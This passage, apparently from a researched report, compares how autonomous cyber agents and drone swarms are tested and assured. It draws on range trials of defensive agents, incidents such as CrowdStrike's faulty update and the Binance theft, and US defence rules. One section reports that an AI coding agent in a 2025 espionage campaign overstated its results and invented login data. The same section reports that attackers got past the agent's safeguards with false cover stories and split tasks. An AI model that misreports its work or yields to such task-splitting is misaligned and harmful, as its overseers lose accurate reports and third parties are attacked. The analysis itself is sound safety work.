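Emulated networks avoid many of these shortcuts, but they are slower and cost more, so developers would like to train agents in a fast simulator that matches them. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) presents a Canadian system that automatically generates its simulator from an emulated network. Cyberwheel also offers both simulation and emulation. Much of the work is still small in scale, though. For example, *Large Language Model-Based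 Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses Cyberwheel to simulate a network of only five computers.

### A test on 37 machines

The most detailed measurements of transfer come from Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents in a simulator and then ran them, without further training, on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The test network had 37 virtual machines, while earlier tests on networks of real software had used fewer than ten computers. It was set up as the network of an organisation that orders spare parts and keeps track of maintenance and salaries.

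An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. It started from a machine that the defender could not see or act on, so the defender could contain the attack but not end it. The "guided" version of Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" version chose targets more randomly and had more techniques.

Every 30 seconds, the agent received new alerts from ordinary monitoring software and could shut down one machine, isolate one from the other parts of the network, or wait. An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each reading, the penalty for a compromised machine was the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings, the penalty for a machine the agent had shut down was its availability rating, and the penalty for an isolated machine was half its availability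 rating. For a machine rated 4 on everything, those penalties are 8, 4 and 2 points. The agent had no command for turning a machine back on, so isolating that machine by mistake at the start would add 480 penalty points over the 240 readings.

The agents represented the network as a set of computers, users and connections instead of a fixed-length list. The same agent can therefore handle a network that gains or loses machines, which solves the problem Lohn and colleagues described. Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed up to three machines before each run, which made no significant difference. But the three were minor machines away from the guided attacker's route, so this does not show that the agent would work in another organisation.

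Nyberg and colleagues trained one agent on perfect alerts and another on alerts with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. They compared both agents with no defence, with a fixed rule that reacts to every alert, and with five people experienced in analysing logs. The table gives average costs (lower is better) with simulated users on the network.

| Defender | Break-ins (exploratory attacker) | Disruption by the defender (exploratory attacker) | Total (exploratory attacker) | Total (guided attacker) |
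|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

All the defenders stopped most of the exploratory attacker's damage. The people and the agent trained on perfect alerts limited the damage equally well, but the agent caused almost twelve times as much disruption. Among the automated defenders, only the agent trained on imperfect alerts did better overall than no defence, and only against the exploratory attacker. Against the guided attacker, which compromised few valuable machines, even the people did no better than no defence.

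False alarms explain much of the result. With no attacker present, the monitoring system falsely reported each type of attack event in an average of 1.7% of readings, and 3.3% when simulated users were active, or about eight false reports of each type over 240 readings. Even the better agent had trained with a false alarm rate of only 1%. Adding users raised its total cost by about 80% against the guided attacker, and roughly doubled the cost of the fixed rule and the other agent. Reacting to false alarms may also have given the attacker more time.

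The problem looked worse in the more realistic setting, as it did with the cloakroom robots. Nyberg and colleagues call the results promising but consider the approach far from practical for a real organisation because it is so sensitive to false alerts. Their comparison with people is less certain than their other results, since only two people faced the exploratory attacker and three faced the guided one.

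The ranking also depends on how the owner weighs disruption against break-ins. On these averages, the better agent would still do as well as no defence against the exploratory attacker if break-ins counted for about 30% less. Against the guided attacker, break-ins would have to count for about 3.4 times as much before the agent was worth having. A hospital and a software company could therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same test.

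### Defenders built on language models

A language model can start work on a network without training on it, because it was already trained on a large amount of text about computers. It can also write its own commands instead of choosing from a short list. These abilities are advantages over the agents above, but they also make testing harder. The Swedish agents could do only two things to any machine, while a language model with access to a terminal can run a practically unlimited range of commands.

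Frazer-Nash's newsletter reports that by early 2025 ARCD had moved language-model agents with no task-specific training into more complex test environments. Researchers have also put teams of language-model and reinforcement-learning agents into the simulated network of CAGE 4. In companies, language models mostly assist human staff. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot among the products that help staff sort suspicious emails, analyse threats and respond to incidents.

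Lazer and colleagues divide such systems into five levels of autonomy. At level 0, a model gives a single answer to a single request. At level 1 it follows explicit instructions, and at level 2 it uses tools according to preset logic. A level 3 system plans and acts with little oversight, and a level 4 system also learns continuously. They rate level 3 as high risk and level 4 as very high risk and hard to audit. They argue that existing assurance methods mostly suit systems that run briefly, have a narrow task or work under close supervision. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can affect its decisions weeks later, long after a two-hour test would have ended.

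A language model can also help train a conventional agent. In the Cyberwheel study with five computers, a language model designed the rewards. The trained defender can be a small program with a fixed list of actions, which is easier to test, but somebody still has to check that the rewards match what the owner wants.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the most advanced language models as attackers on cyber ranges. AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* describes tests of how well seven models could carry out long sequences of attack steps on two purpose-built ranges. A model's score in such a test is not evidence that it would defend a network well, because an attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender has to recognise many possible routes and keep the network usable.

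These attack tests could still improve the tests of defenders. Hicks and colleagues suggest using language models as varied and adaptive attackers, and as simulated users. Stopping a model that changes its approach after each failure is a harder test for a defender than stopping a scripted attack. But the result would go out of date quickly, because each new generation of models may bring a stronger attacker.

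### What the tests could support in a safety case

The Swedish test could support a narrow claim, such as that training with imperfect alerts reduced the total cost on this network against these two attackers. It could also support a decision not to let the agents act alone, because they caused needless disruption, a serious hazard, under fairly realistic conditions. Developers also have a clear target, since people using the same two commands achieved the same protection with much less disruption.

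The test was too small to support a claim that serious mistakes are rare. Each agent completed about 30 runs, spread over four combinations of attacker and users. Even if an agent made no serious mistakes in those runs, its true rate could be almost 10% per run at 95% confidence. For a single combination, with about eight runs, it could be over 30%. Results also varied widely between runs. With users present, the better agent's cost against the exploratory attacker had a mean of 8,597 and a standard deviation of 4,745.

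More runs would help. Thirty two-hour runs, or 60 hours, without a certain mistake show only that it happens less than about once in 20 hours. Showing that it happens less than once a year would take about three years of running without it. A thousand copies of the range could supply that in just over a day, but they would need 37,000 virtual machines. A simulator could do it more cheaply, but would give weaker evidence about the real network. Repeated runs against the same attacker would also give little evidence of how the agent would perform against one that looks for its weaknesses, for the reasons given in the previous section.

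An owner would also need to know what the agent does when there is no attack. Every scored run in the Swedish test included one, whereas most two-hour periods on a real network do not. If one period in a thousand contained the exploratory attack, the better agent would save 2,278 points in that period compared with no defence. It would lose that benefit if it caused just over 2 points of needless disruption in each of the other 999 periods, which is the penalty for isolating one important machine for 30 seconds. This calculation is biased against the agent, because a real break-in can do damage for weeks and staff could soon reconnect the machine. But it shows why QinetiQ's comparison with no attacker belongs in the safety case.

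Software limits like those in the previous section would provide some of the strongest evidence, because the owner can calculate the worst disruption they allow. Range tests could then show whether the agent is useful within those limits. If the agent can write its own commands, the owner would first have to show that the limits cover every command that matters.

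## What cyber incidents show about containment and shared faults

Incidents on working networks provide evidence that a cyber range cannot, because nobody built those networks for a test. Of the five conditions, they are mainly relevant to whether a tool stays inside its intended domain and whether failures are independent. Most of the best-documented cases involved no AI, so they show how software spreads and fails rather than how an agent makes decisions.

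### Stuxnet and NotPetya

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). Its apparent target was one uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz in Iran, but by late September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Roughly 60% were in Iran, and the others were in more than 150 countries.

Stuxnet's developers tried to limit its spread and effects. The worm could infect only a limited number of computers from one USB drive, and it had an expiry date in June 2012. It also checked what equipment it had reached, and interfered only with machinery set up like the centrifuges at Natanz. Outside analysts estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges, but there is no reliable estimate of the total financial cost. Copies of the worm spread far beyond the plant, but its physical effects apparently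 stayed there, since no physical damage elsewhere is well documented. A containment claim for a cyber tool needs to cover both where the program may run and where it may have an effect.

NotPetya had no comparable check on whose computers it damaged. In June 2017, attackers distributed it through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to get their files back by paying. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Ukraine was the apparent target. The program spread to other countries through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

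NotPetya is weak evidence that people try to contain software and fail, because the attackers may have expected it to spread and not cared. It is better evidence that a country's borders will not contain software on their own.

Neither program was an AI agent. Both followed instructions fixed in advance, so their behaviour is not evidence of whether an agent would keep to its orders. They do show that a program can leave its intended domain without deciding to, by copying itself to whatever it can reach. An agent that can copy itself could do the same. If it also chose its own route, its owner would find it harder to predict where it might end up, although a capable agent might recognise more reliably than Stuxnet that it was in the wrong place.

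A deliberate limit on copying can also fail because of one badly chosen number. The Morris worm of November 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy, but installed another one time in seven even if it did, in case an administrator had faked the answer. A computer that the worm reached 70 times would collect about ten extra copies. The copies overloaded thousands of machines, and the worm infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet.

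### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best evidence about shared faults comes from a CrowdStrike outage that no attacker caused. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers, partly in the kernel of the operating system. The company releases new versions of the program, which it calls the sensor, from time to time. It also releases small files of detection rules, which list suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, a report on the company's testimony to Congress.

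One of these rules files caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault back five months:

1. In February 2024, a new sensor version added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the way Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In testing, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, meaning "match anything", so the sensor never needed to read it. The first rules that customers received used the same wildcard and worked normally.
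3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a new version of the file, called Channel File 291. One of its rules required a specific match in the 21st field.
4. A checking program approved the file, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.
5. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. It read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

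CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27 (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, 2024), an average of about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes. The crashes disrupted air travel, health care and other business for several days.

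Staged release did not prevent the outage because CrowdStrike used it only for the sensor. New sensor versions went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Rules files went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike regarded them as configuration data rather than code, so it did not put them through the same checks, much as the Orlando crew checked the drones but not the settings for the show. The sensor's staged release could not have revealed the mismatch either, because the mismatch was harmless until a rule used the 21st field.

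Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it received the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. At ten minutes each, 8.5 million computers would take about 1.4 million hours of work. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before.

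Spare computers helped little if they ran the same sensor, just as extra robots help little against a shared software fault. The checking program was not an independent safeguard, because it relied on the same wrong number as the rules it checked. The update did not affect Macs and Linux machines, which ran different software, or Windows computers that missed it because they stayed offline for those 78 minutes. Staged release deliberately creates the same difference in timing.

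CrowdStrike has since made changes at several points:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of inputs defined with the number supplied | The tool that builds the sensor now compares them |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the length of the list first |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests put a specific value in every field, and CrowdStrike tests every new set of rules |
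| Every customer received new rules at once | Rules go to gradually larger groups, with time to spot problems and withdraw them |
| Customers could not delay new rules | Customers can set a schedule for each group of computers or stay on a chosen version |
| Crashed computers needed repair by hand | The sensor detects repeated crashes and switches the computer to safe mode |

CrowdStrike describes the last change, and the option to stay on a chosen version, in *One Year Later* (2025), its own account of its progress. The company also hired two outside firms to review the code.

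Staged release limits the damage from a fault but doesn't make faults rarer. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the computers it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike sends out 11 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If just one in 10,000 contained a serious fault that passed every test, one would reach customers about every two and a half years. At the hearing, a congressman said that some of CrowdStrike's competitors considered its pace of updates unsafe. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified, said the company would not slow down because it has to keep up with attackers. The same need for speed will create pressure to shorten the wait between stages.

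A fault also has to become noticeable during that waiting time. A crash is obvious within minutes. An AI agent that had learned to block a legitimate but rarely used program might pass through every stage unnoticed, because the computers would keep working. The CrowdStrike file contained no AI, only fixed patterns to match, but a company could distribute a faulty agent to millions of computers through the same kind of channel.

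### An AI agent used for espionage

Attackers have since used AI agents in real attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that can write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of break-ins.

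Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for two to six hours, and a person then reviewed the results for 5 to 20 minutes. The review took about 4% to 5% of the total time, well below the 10% to 20% human share that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign.

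The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But Anthropic gives no error rate, and the campaign used a model from 2025, so these mistakes are a poor guide to what newer models would do.

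The campaign is evidence that a provider's restrictions on use can fail, but not that an agent escaped from the people directing it. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, and the attackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, as the planted note did with the simulated surveillance drones. The attackers' own limits on the agent may have held, since Anthropic describes no case in which it targeted an organisation that people had not selected.

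The case is also relevant to shared faults, because the agent worked on several targets at once and the attackers apparently did not need a new deception for each copy.

Anthropic could stop the agent by banning the attackers' accounts, because the agent ran on a commercial service. Nobody could intervene this way against NotPetya. Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days as it identified them. The bans did not necessarily remove the attackers from the networks they had entered, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. No provider can ban attackers who run a model on their own computers.

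### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group. North Korea denies the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, they used a fake job interview to get malicious software onto a second engineer's computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI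 tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they began moving the money.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) puts more emphasis on AI, but the facts don't fully support its headline. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI model write most of a program. The first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, but a tampered copy of ordinary software from a malicious advertisement infected the computer. Binance had replaced that computer months before the theft.

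Ori Segal, who runs a security company called Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, responded to the theft by saying that AI is making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The known steps of this theft fit Segal's description better, though Zhao may be right about hacking in general. Segal has a commercial interest, since Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls.

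The theft is evidence about containment because the AI tool gave the attackers a way into systems that they could not easily reach themselves. As far as the published timeline shows, the tool never left Binance's network. It is unclear from Constantin's account whether the attackers tricked the tool or used it as the engineer could have done. Better resistance to hostile instructions would help against trickery. If the tool was only carrying out requests from an apparently authorised user, Binance would have needed to give it less access or check each sensitive request separately.

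### How fast, how far, and who could stop it

Machine speed mattered mainly at the end of the Binance theft. After the attackers used the AI tool, Binance had nine days to notice. Once the attackers began moving money, they emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours in total.

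Accidents in physical fleets can be just as sudden:

| Incident | How fast harm spread | How far it spread | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne light show | Contact lost with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds | 427 drones, over a closed harbour | The pilot, but the drones could not hold position in the wind |
| Orlando light show | Soon after take-off | About 48 drones and one injured child | The pilot, who judged that stopping would be more dangerous |
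| US Navy boat collision | One impact | Two boats | Nobody identified in the press report |
| NotPetya | Within hours in many companies | Many countries | Each victim, on its own network |
| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers worldwide | CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, but customers had to repair the computers |
| Espionage campaign | Hours for a single stage | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins | Anthropic, by banning accounts |
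| Binance theft | Minutes for the first five wallets | One company, about $6.3 billion | Binance, with other firms able to freeze some of the money |

The two incidents differed more in how many machines the fault could reach than in how fast it reached them. The Melbourne fleet lost contact with drones at a rate of about 1,200 a minute, but it had only 500 drones, so the losses could not have continued at that rate for even half a minute. The CrowdStrike file reached computers about 90 times as fast for over an hour. No light show could fail on that scale, although a faulty update from a drone manufacturer might ground its drones in many countries at once.

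Distance from the machines also affects who can act. The Melbourne pilot was on site and responsible for the whole fleet. In the CrowdStrike outage, the company that caused the problem could not reach the crashed computers, which left them to people who had not chosen the update.

Physical harm is often harder to undo, though. Customers could repair the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed, and by 3 November other firms and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of Binance's money, or 45%, but nobody could undo the Orlando child's injuries. Cyber incidents can also cause lasting harm, for example by delaying hospital treatment, but this is harder to count than drones in a harbour.

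### Successes that nobody reports

These incidents don't show how often containment fails. Suppose governments use 1,000 offensive programs and ten spread beyond their targets. If only those ten become public, every program the public knows about will have escaped, although the true rate is 1%. Similarly, a security product that correctly isolates one infected computer rarely makes the news unless its maker publishes the case, as Microsoft did with QNET.

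The record of shared faults is just as one-sided. CrowdStrike is a rare case where the number of updates is public, at 10 to 12 a day. At that rate, failures on the scale of July 2024 appear to be very uncommon per update, but the figure doesn't measure how often a smaller fault affected only a few customers.

Some failures also go unreported because victims miss them or keep quiet about them. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. Attackers who avoid commercial services are therefore harder to stop and to count.

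## What defence rules and practitioners say about the two cases

Armed forces have to approve autonomous systems without a full record of how such systems fail, so the evidence their rules require matters a great deal. The main American rule covers armed drones and excludes cyber agents. Neither the rule nor the official who defended the exclusion in 2023 compared the two, so the exclusion is not official support for the claim that cyber agents are harder to assure. Anyone who wants a comparison has to assemble it from separate documents.

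### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban them, but their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each target.

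A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group of targets, but naming a general type of target does not count as selection. Whether a swarm is semi-autonomous can therefore depend on the wording of an order. If an operator sends twenty drones to attack one column of tanks, the drones could divide the tanks among themselves and still count as semi-autonomous. If the order were to destroy every tank of a certain model in a valley, the same drones with the same software would be autonomous weapons.

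Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation and realistic testing. The directive requires:

- tests in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures
- analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior"
- repeated cyber tests, to check that the weapon can withstand attacks on its software
- for weapons that use AI, tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data
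- further testing after changes, and monitoring in use to show when the design or surroundings have changed enough to need it.

The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. These requirements give each attack a bounded operating domain and a fallback, though a drone that breaks off an attack still needs a safe place to land.

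The directive gives the least guidance on whether machines fail independently. Its definition of failure includes coding errors, jamming and enemy infiltration of suppliers, any of which could affect a whole swarm at once. But it does not separately require teams to work out how many machines one fault could disable. A team could test a drone thoroughly and still not know what a shared fault would do to a hundred of them.

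The rule on emergent behaviour also leaves a lot to the testers' judgement. When an update creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of it. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects the status of "the system", which could mean one drone or the whole swarm. Suppose an update gives each drone a sixth mode in addition to searching, tracking, attacking, returning and landing. That adds one state to test for a single drone, but about 51 million combinations for ten drones considered together. Counting only how many drones are in each mode, as in the cloakroom model, reduces the 51 million to 2,002.

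The directive also sets no failure rate. Its standard is risk at "acceptable levels", and it specifies that this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking anything. Under another clause, the Pentagon's research office must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. If the threshold were one unintended attack in 1,000, then by the rule of three, showing that a system met it would take about 3,000 realistic test attacks without a mistake.

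The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), has much the same structure, but some of the changes affect swarms.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing achieves | It will "ensure" that weapons work as expected | It will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Emergent behaviour | Behaviour that results from complex surroundings | Any unanticipated emergent behaviour |
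| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons |

Changing "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" brings the directive closer to what assurance can deliver. The wider wording on emergence also suits swarms better, because swarm behaviour can arise from interactions between the drones as well as from their surroundings.

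### Which systems need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, but the third official differs. At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check the test results and whether monitoring is in place.

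A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected opponents change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A swarm approved for open desert might need a new review before fighting in a city. This follows the principle in Dstl's guide that evidence from one setting does not carry over to another.

The officials must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fast update can fix a fault, but it can also spread one, as the CrowdStrike update did. The directive therefore requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it does not require the military to release updates in stages.

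Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from senior review but must still be tested. The table shows how the 2023 rules would apply to systems like those described earlier if American forces wanted to field them.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed search drones, like those from Delft | No | No |
| Drones that attack only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No, if they have no autonomous mode |
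| A drone that chooses its own target, as in the Swedish test | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised drones that intercept missiles fired at an occupied base | Yes | No |
| A weapon that picks out enemy radars and jams them | Yes | No, if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment |
| A program that disables the same radars by hacking them | No | No |
| An agent that isolates infected computers on a military network | No | No |

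The directive therefore leaves out many physical swarms as well as cyber agents. Three surveillance drones that jointly compile a forbidden profile would be outside its scope if unarmed, however sensitive the information. Its scope depends on whether a system is a weapon and how it applies force, not on how hard it is to predict.

The exemption for missile defence requires an operator who can step in and stop the weapon before it causes unacceptable damage. That is hard to do with a large swarm. If 50 drones each chose a target within the same minute, an operator checking them one at a time would have 1.2 seconds for each. The operator would need a command that stops the whole group, and the drones would need somewhere safe to go afterwards. The 2023 version also added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, so a swarm's armed escorts could avoid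 senior review too.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exclusion, but another part of the directive still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons.

### The exclusion of cyber systems

The 2012 directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 version excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The 2023 wording may be slightly broader because it no longer mentions operations, but the 2023 glossary does not define "cyberspace capabilities".

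Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, explained the exclusion to reporters on the day the 2023 version took effect. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, he said that several other policies already governed how the military develops and uses cyber systems, so the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time".

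If Horowitz was right, the weapons directive does not cover cyber agents, but other rules do. His reported answer does not identify those rules, so it is unclear from the answer whether they require as much testing. Nor is he reported to have suggested that cyber agents are too difficult to test.

The Pentagon did not reconsider the question in 2023 either. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that January that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Officials renewing the directive to meet that deadline had little reason to reopen its scope, particularly if that would have meant negotiating with the offices responsible for cyber policy.

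The two radar examples in the table show how artificial the boundary can be. One system jams an enemy radar with radio signals and the other disables it with malicious software. The effect on the radar may be much the same, and in both cases a commander would want to know whether the system might hit the wrong target. The malware may well be harder to contain, because it might spread to other computers after the attack. If so, it needs more evidence than the jammer, but the directive does not require any for it.

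### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also replaced the directive's ten-year review cycle with annual reviews. It does not specify whether the update should keep the cyber exclusion.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and so whether the exclusion has survived. In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was still discussing what the update should contain, and argued that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

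The speed of the process worried Gallego (2026), a US senator, who wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to a wider argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing.

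The memorandum partly supports both sides of that argument. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing, verification and validation. Trials against opponents who adapt take time, and they are the part of the directive that matters most for swarms in war. A shorter approval process would weaken the evidence if it removed those trials, but not necessarily if it removed only paperwork.

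The memorandum covers much more than the directive. It applies to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt, including software that never controls a weapon. All of it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so a cyber agent has to meet the same four general requirements as a drone swarm.

Reliability is defined as performing as required "under given conditions", which engineers can test once somebody has stated them. The definition of robustness includes keeping up performance outside the intended conditions. No test can cover all of these, so engineers would have to say which ones they mean, such as twice the expected wind for a drone or a newly installed program for a cyber agent.

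Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. In a swarm, engineers can shape each drone's rules and still get group behaviour they did not want. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it when necessary. A commander can see a drone in the wrong place, but may never find out that a cyber agent has leaked a document.

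Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could protect soldiers from a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. But it would also prevent a supplier from stopping an agent in an emergency, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The military would therefore need its own way to shut down every copy of an agent, including any the agent had started itself.

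Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable under the memorandum. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out, this places responsibility in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A commander can give orders and withdraw a system at once, which a regulator usually cannot do. But the most useful public evidence about the Orlando and Melbourne accidents came from investigators outside the companies involved. If a military swarm fails and only the chain of command investigates, engineers elsewhere may learn nothing from the failure.

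### Software that commands the drones

*Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the updated directive should do more to cover software. In modern war, a program may combine sensor data, select targets and decide which drone attacks them. CSIS points out that the existing definition depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, so such a program could count as an autonomous weapon even though it runs on a server. In practice, CSIS argues, people still apply the definition to the drone or missile.

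CSIS would extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs a whole force. This would close an important gap, because if an operator's program chose the wrong target for 200 drones, testing each drone's sensors and motors would not have found the fault.

CSIS wants the directive to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That definition might also include some cyber agents, since Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges and an AI agent could do similar damage. But CSIS does not discuss the directive's cyber exclusion. If the Pentagon adopted the definition and kept the exclusion, a program that wrecked a factory's machinery through its computers would still be exempt, while one that sent drones to bomb the factory would be covered.

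One argument for such software is that drones need many people today. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, who fly it, watch the sensor feeds, prepare the explosive and decide whether to attack. At that ratio, a hundred drones would need 300 to 600 people. CSIS concludes that only software can reduce this burden, and wants the US military to own a single system that can direct any approved drone from any manufacturer.

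That would make drones easier to coordinate, but their failures would be less independent. CSIS complains that each American service and each manufacturer has been building its own software. This is wasteful, but a fault in the Army's software might leave the Navy's drones working. With one shared system, the same fault or intruder could affect all the services. The military would need staged updates, as CrowdStrike's customers did, and drones that could fall back safely without the shared system.

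CSIS also recommends testing autonomy in exercises now, and studying after each mission how the software behaved and where it failed. This would provide some of the evidence missing from the Ukrainian mission totals. CSIS argues for speed on the grounds that Russia already uses fully autonomous drones and learns from every attack. But it also writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest. This more cautious description supports controlled trials more strongly than rapid deployment.

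The evidence from soldiers in the CSIS analysis is thin. CSIS interviewed Army units, which said they were struggling with ill-fitting versions of a tactical app, but it does not report the number of units or the questions it asked. Software that does not suit its users is a problem of validation more than of autonomy. A swarm could pass its technical tests and still fail because the operator's screen does not show what the drones are about to do, a problem the Norwegian trainees had with only three drones.

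Lohn and colleagues found more basic gaps in cyber defence testing. These gaps support the view that cyber agents are technically difficult to assure, but they do not explain the Pentagon's exclusion, which was already more than ten years old when the study appeared.
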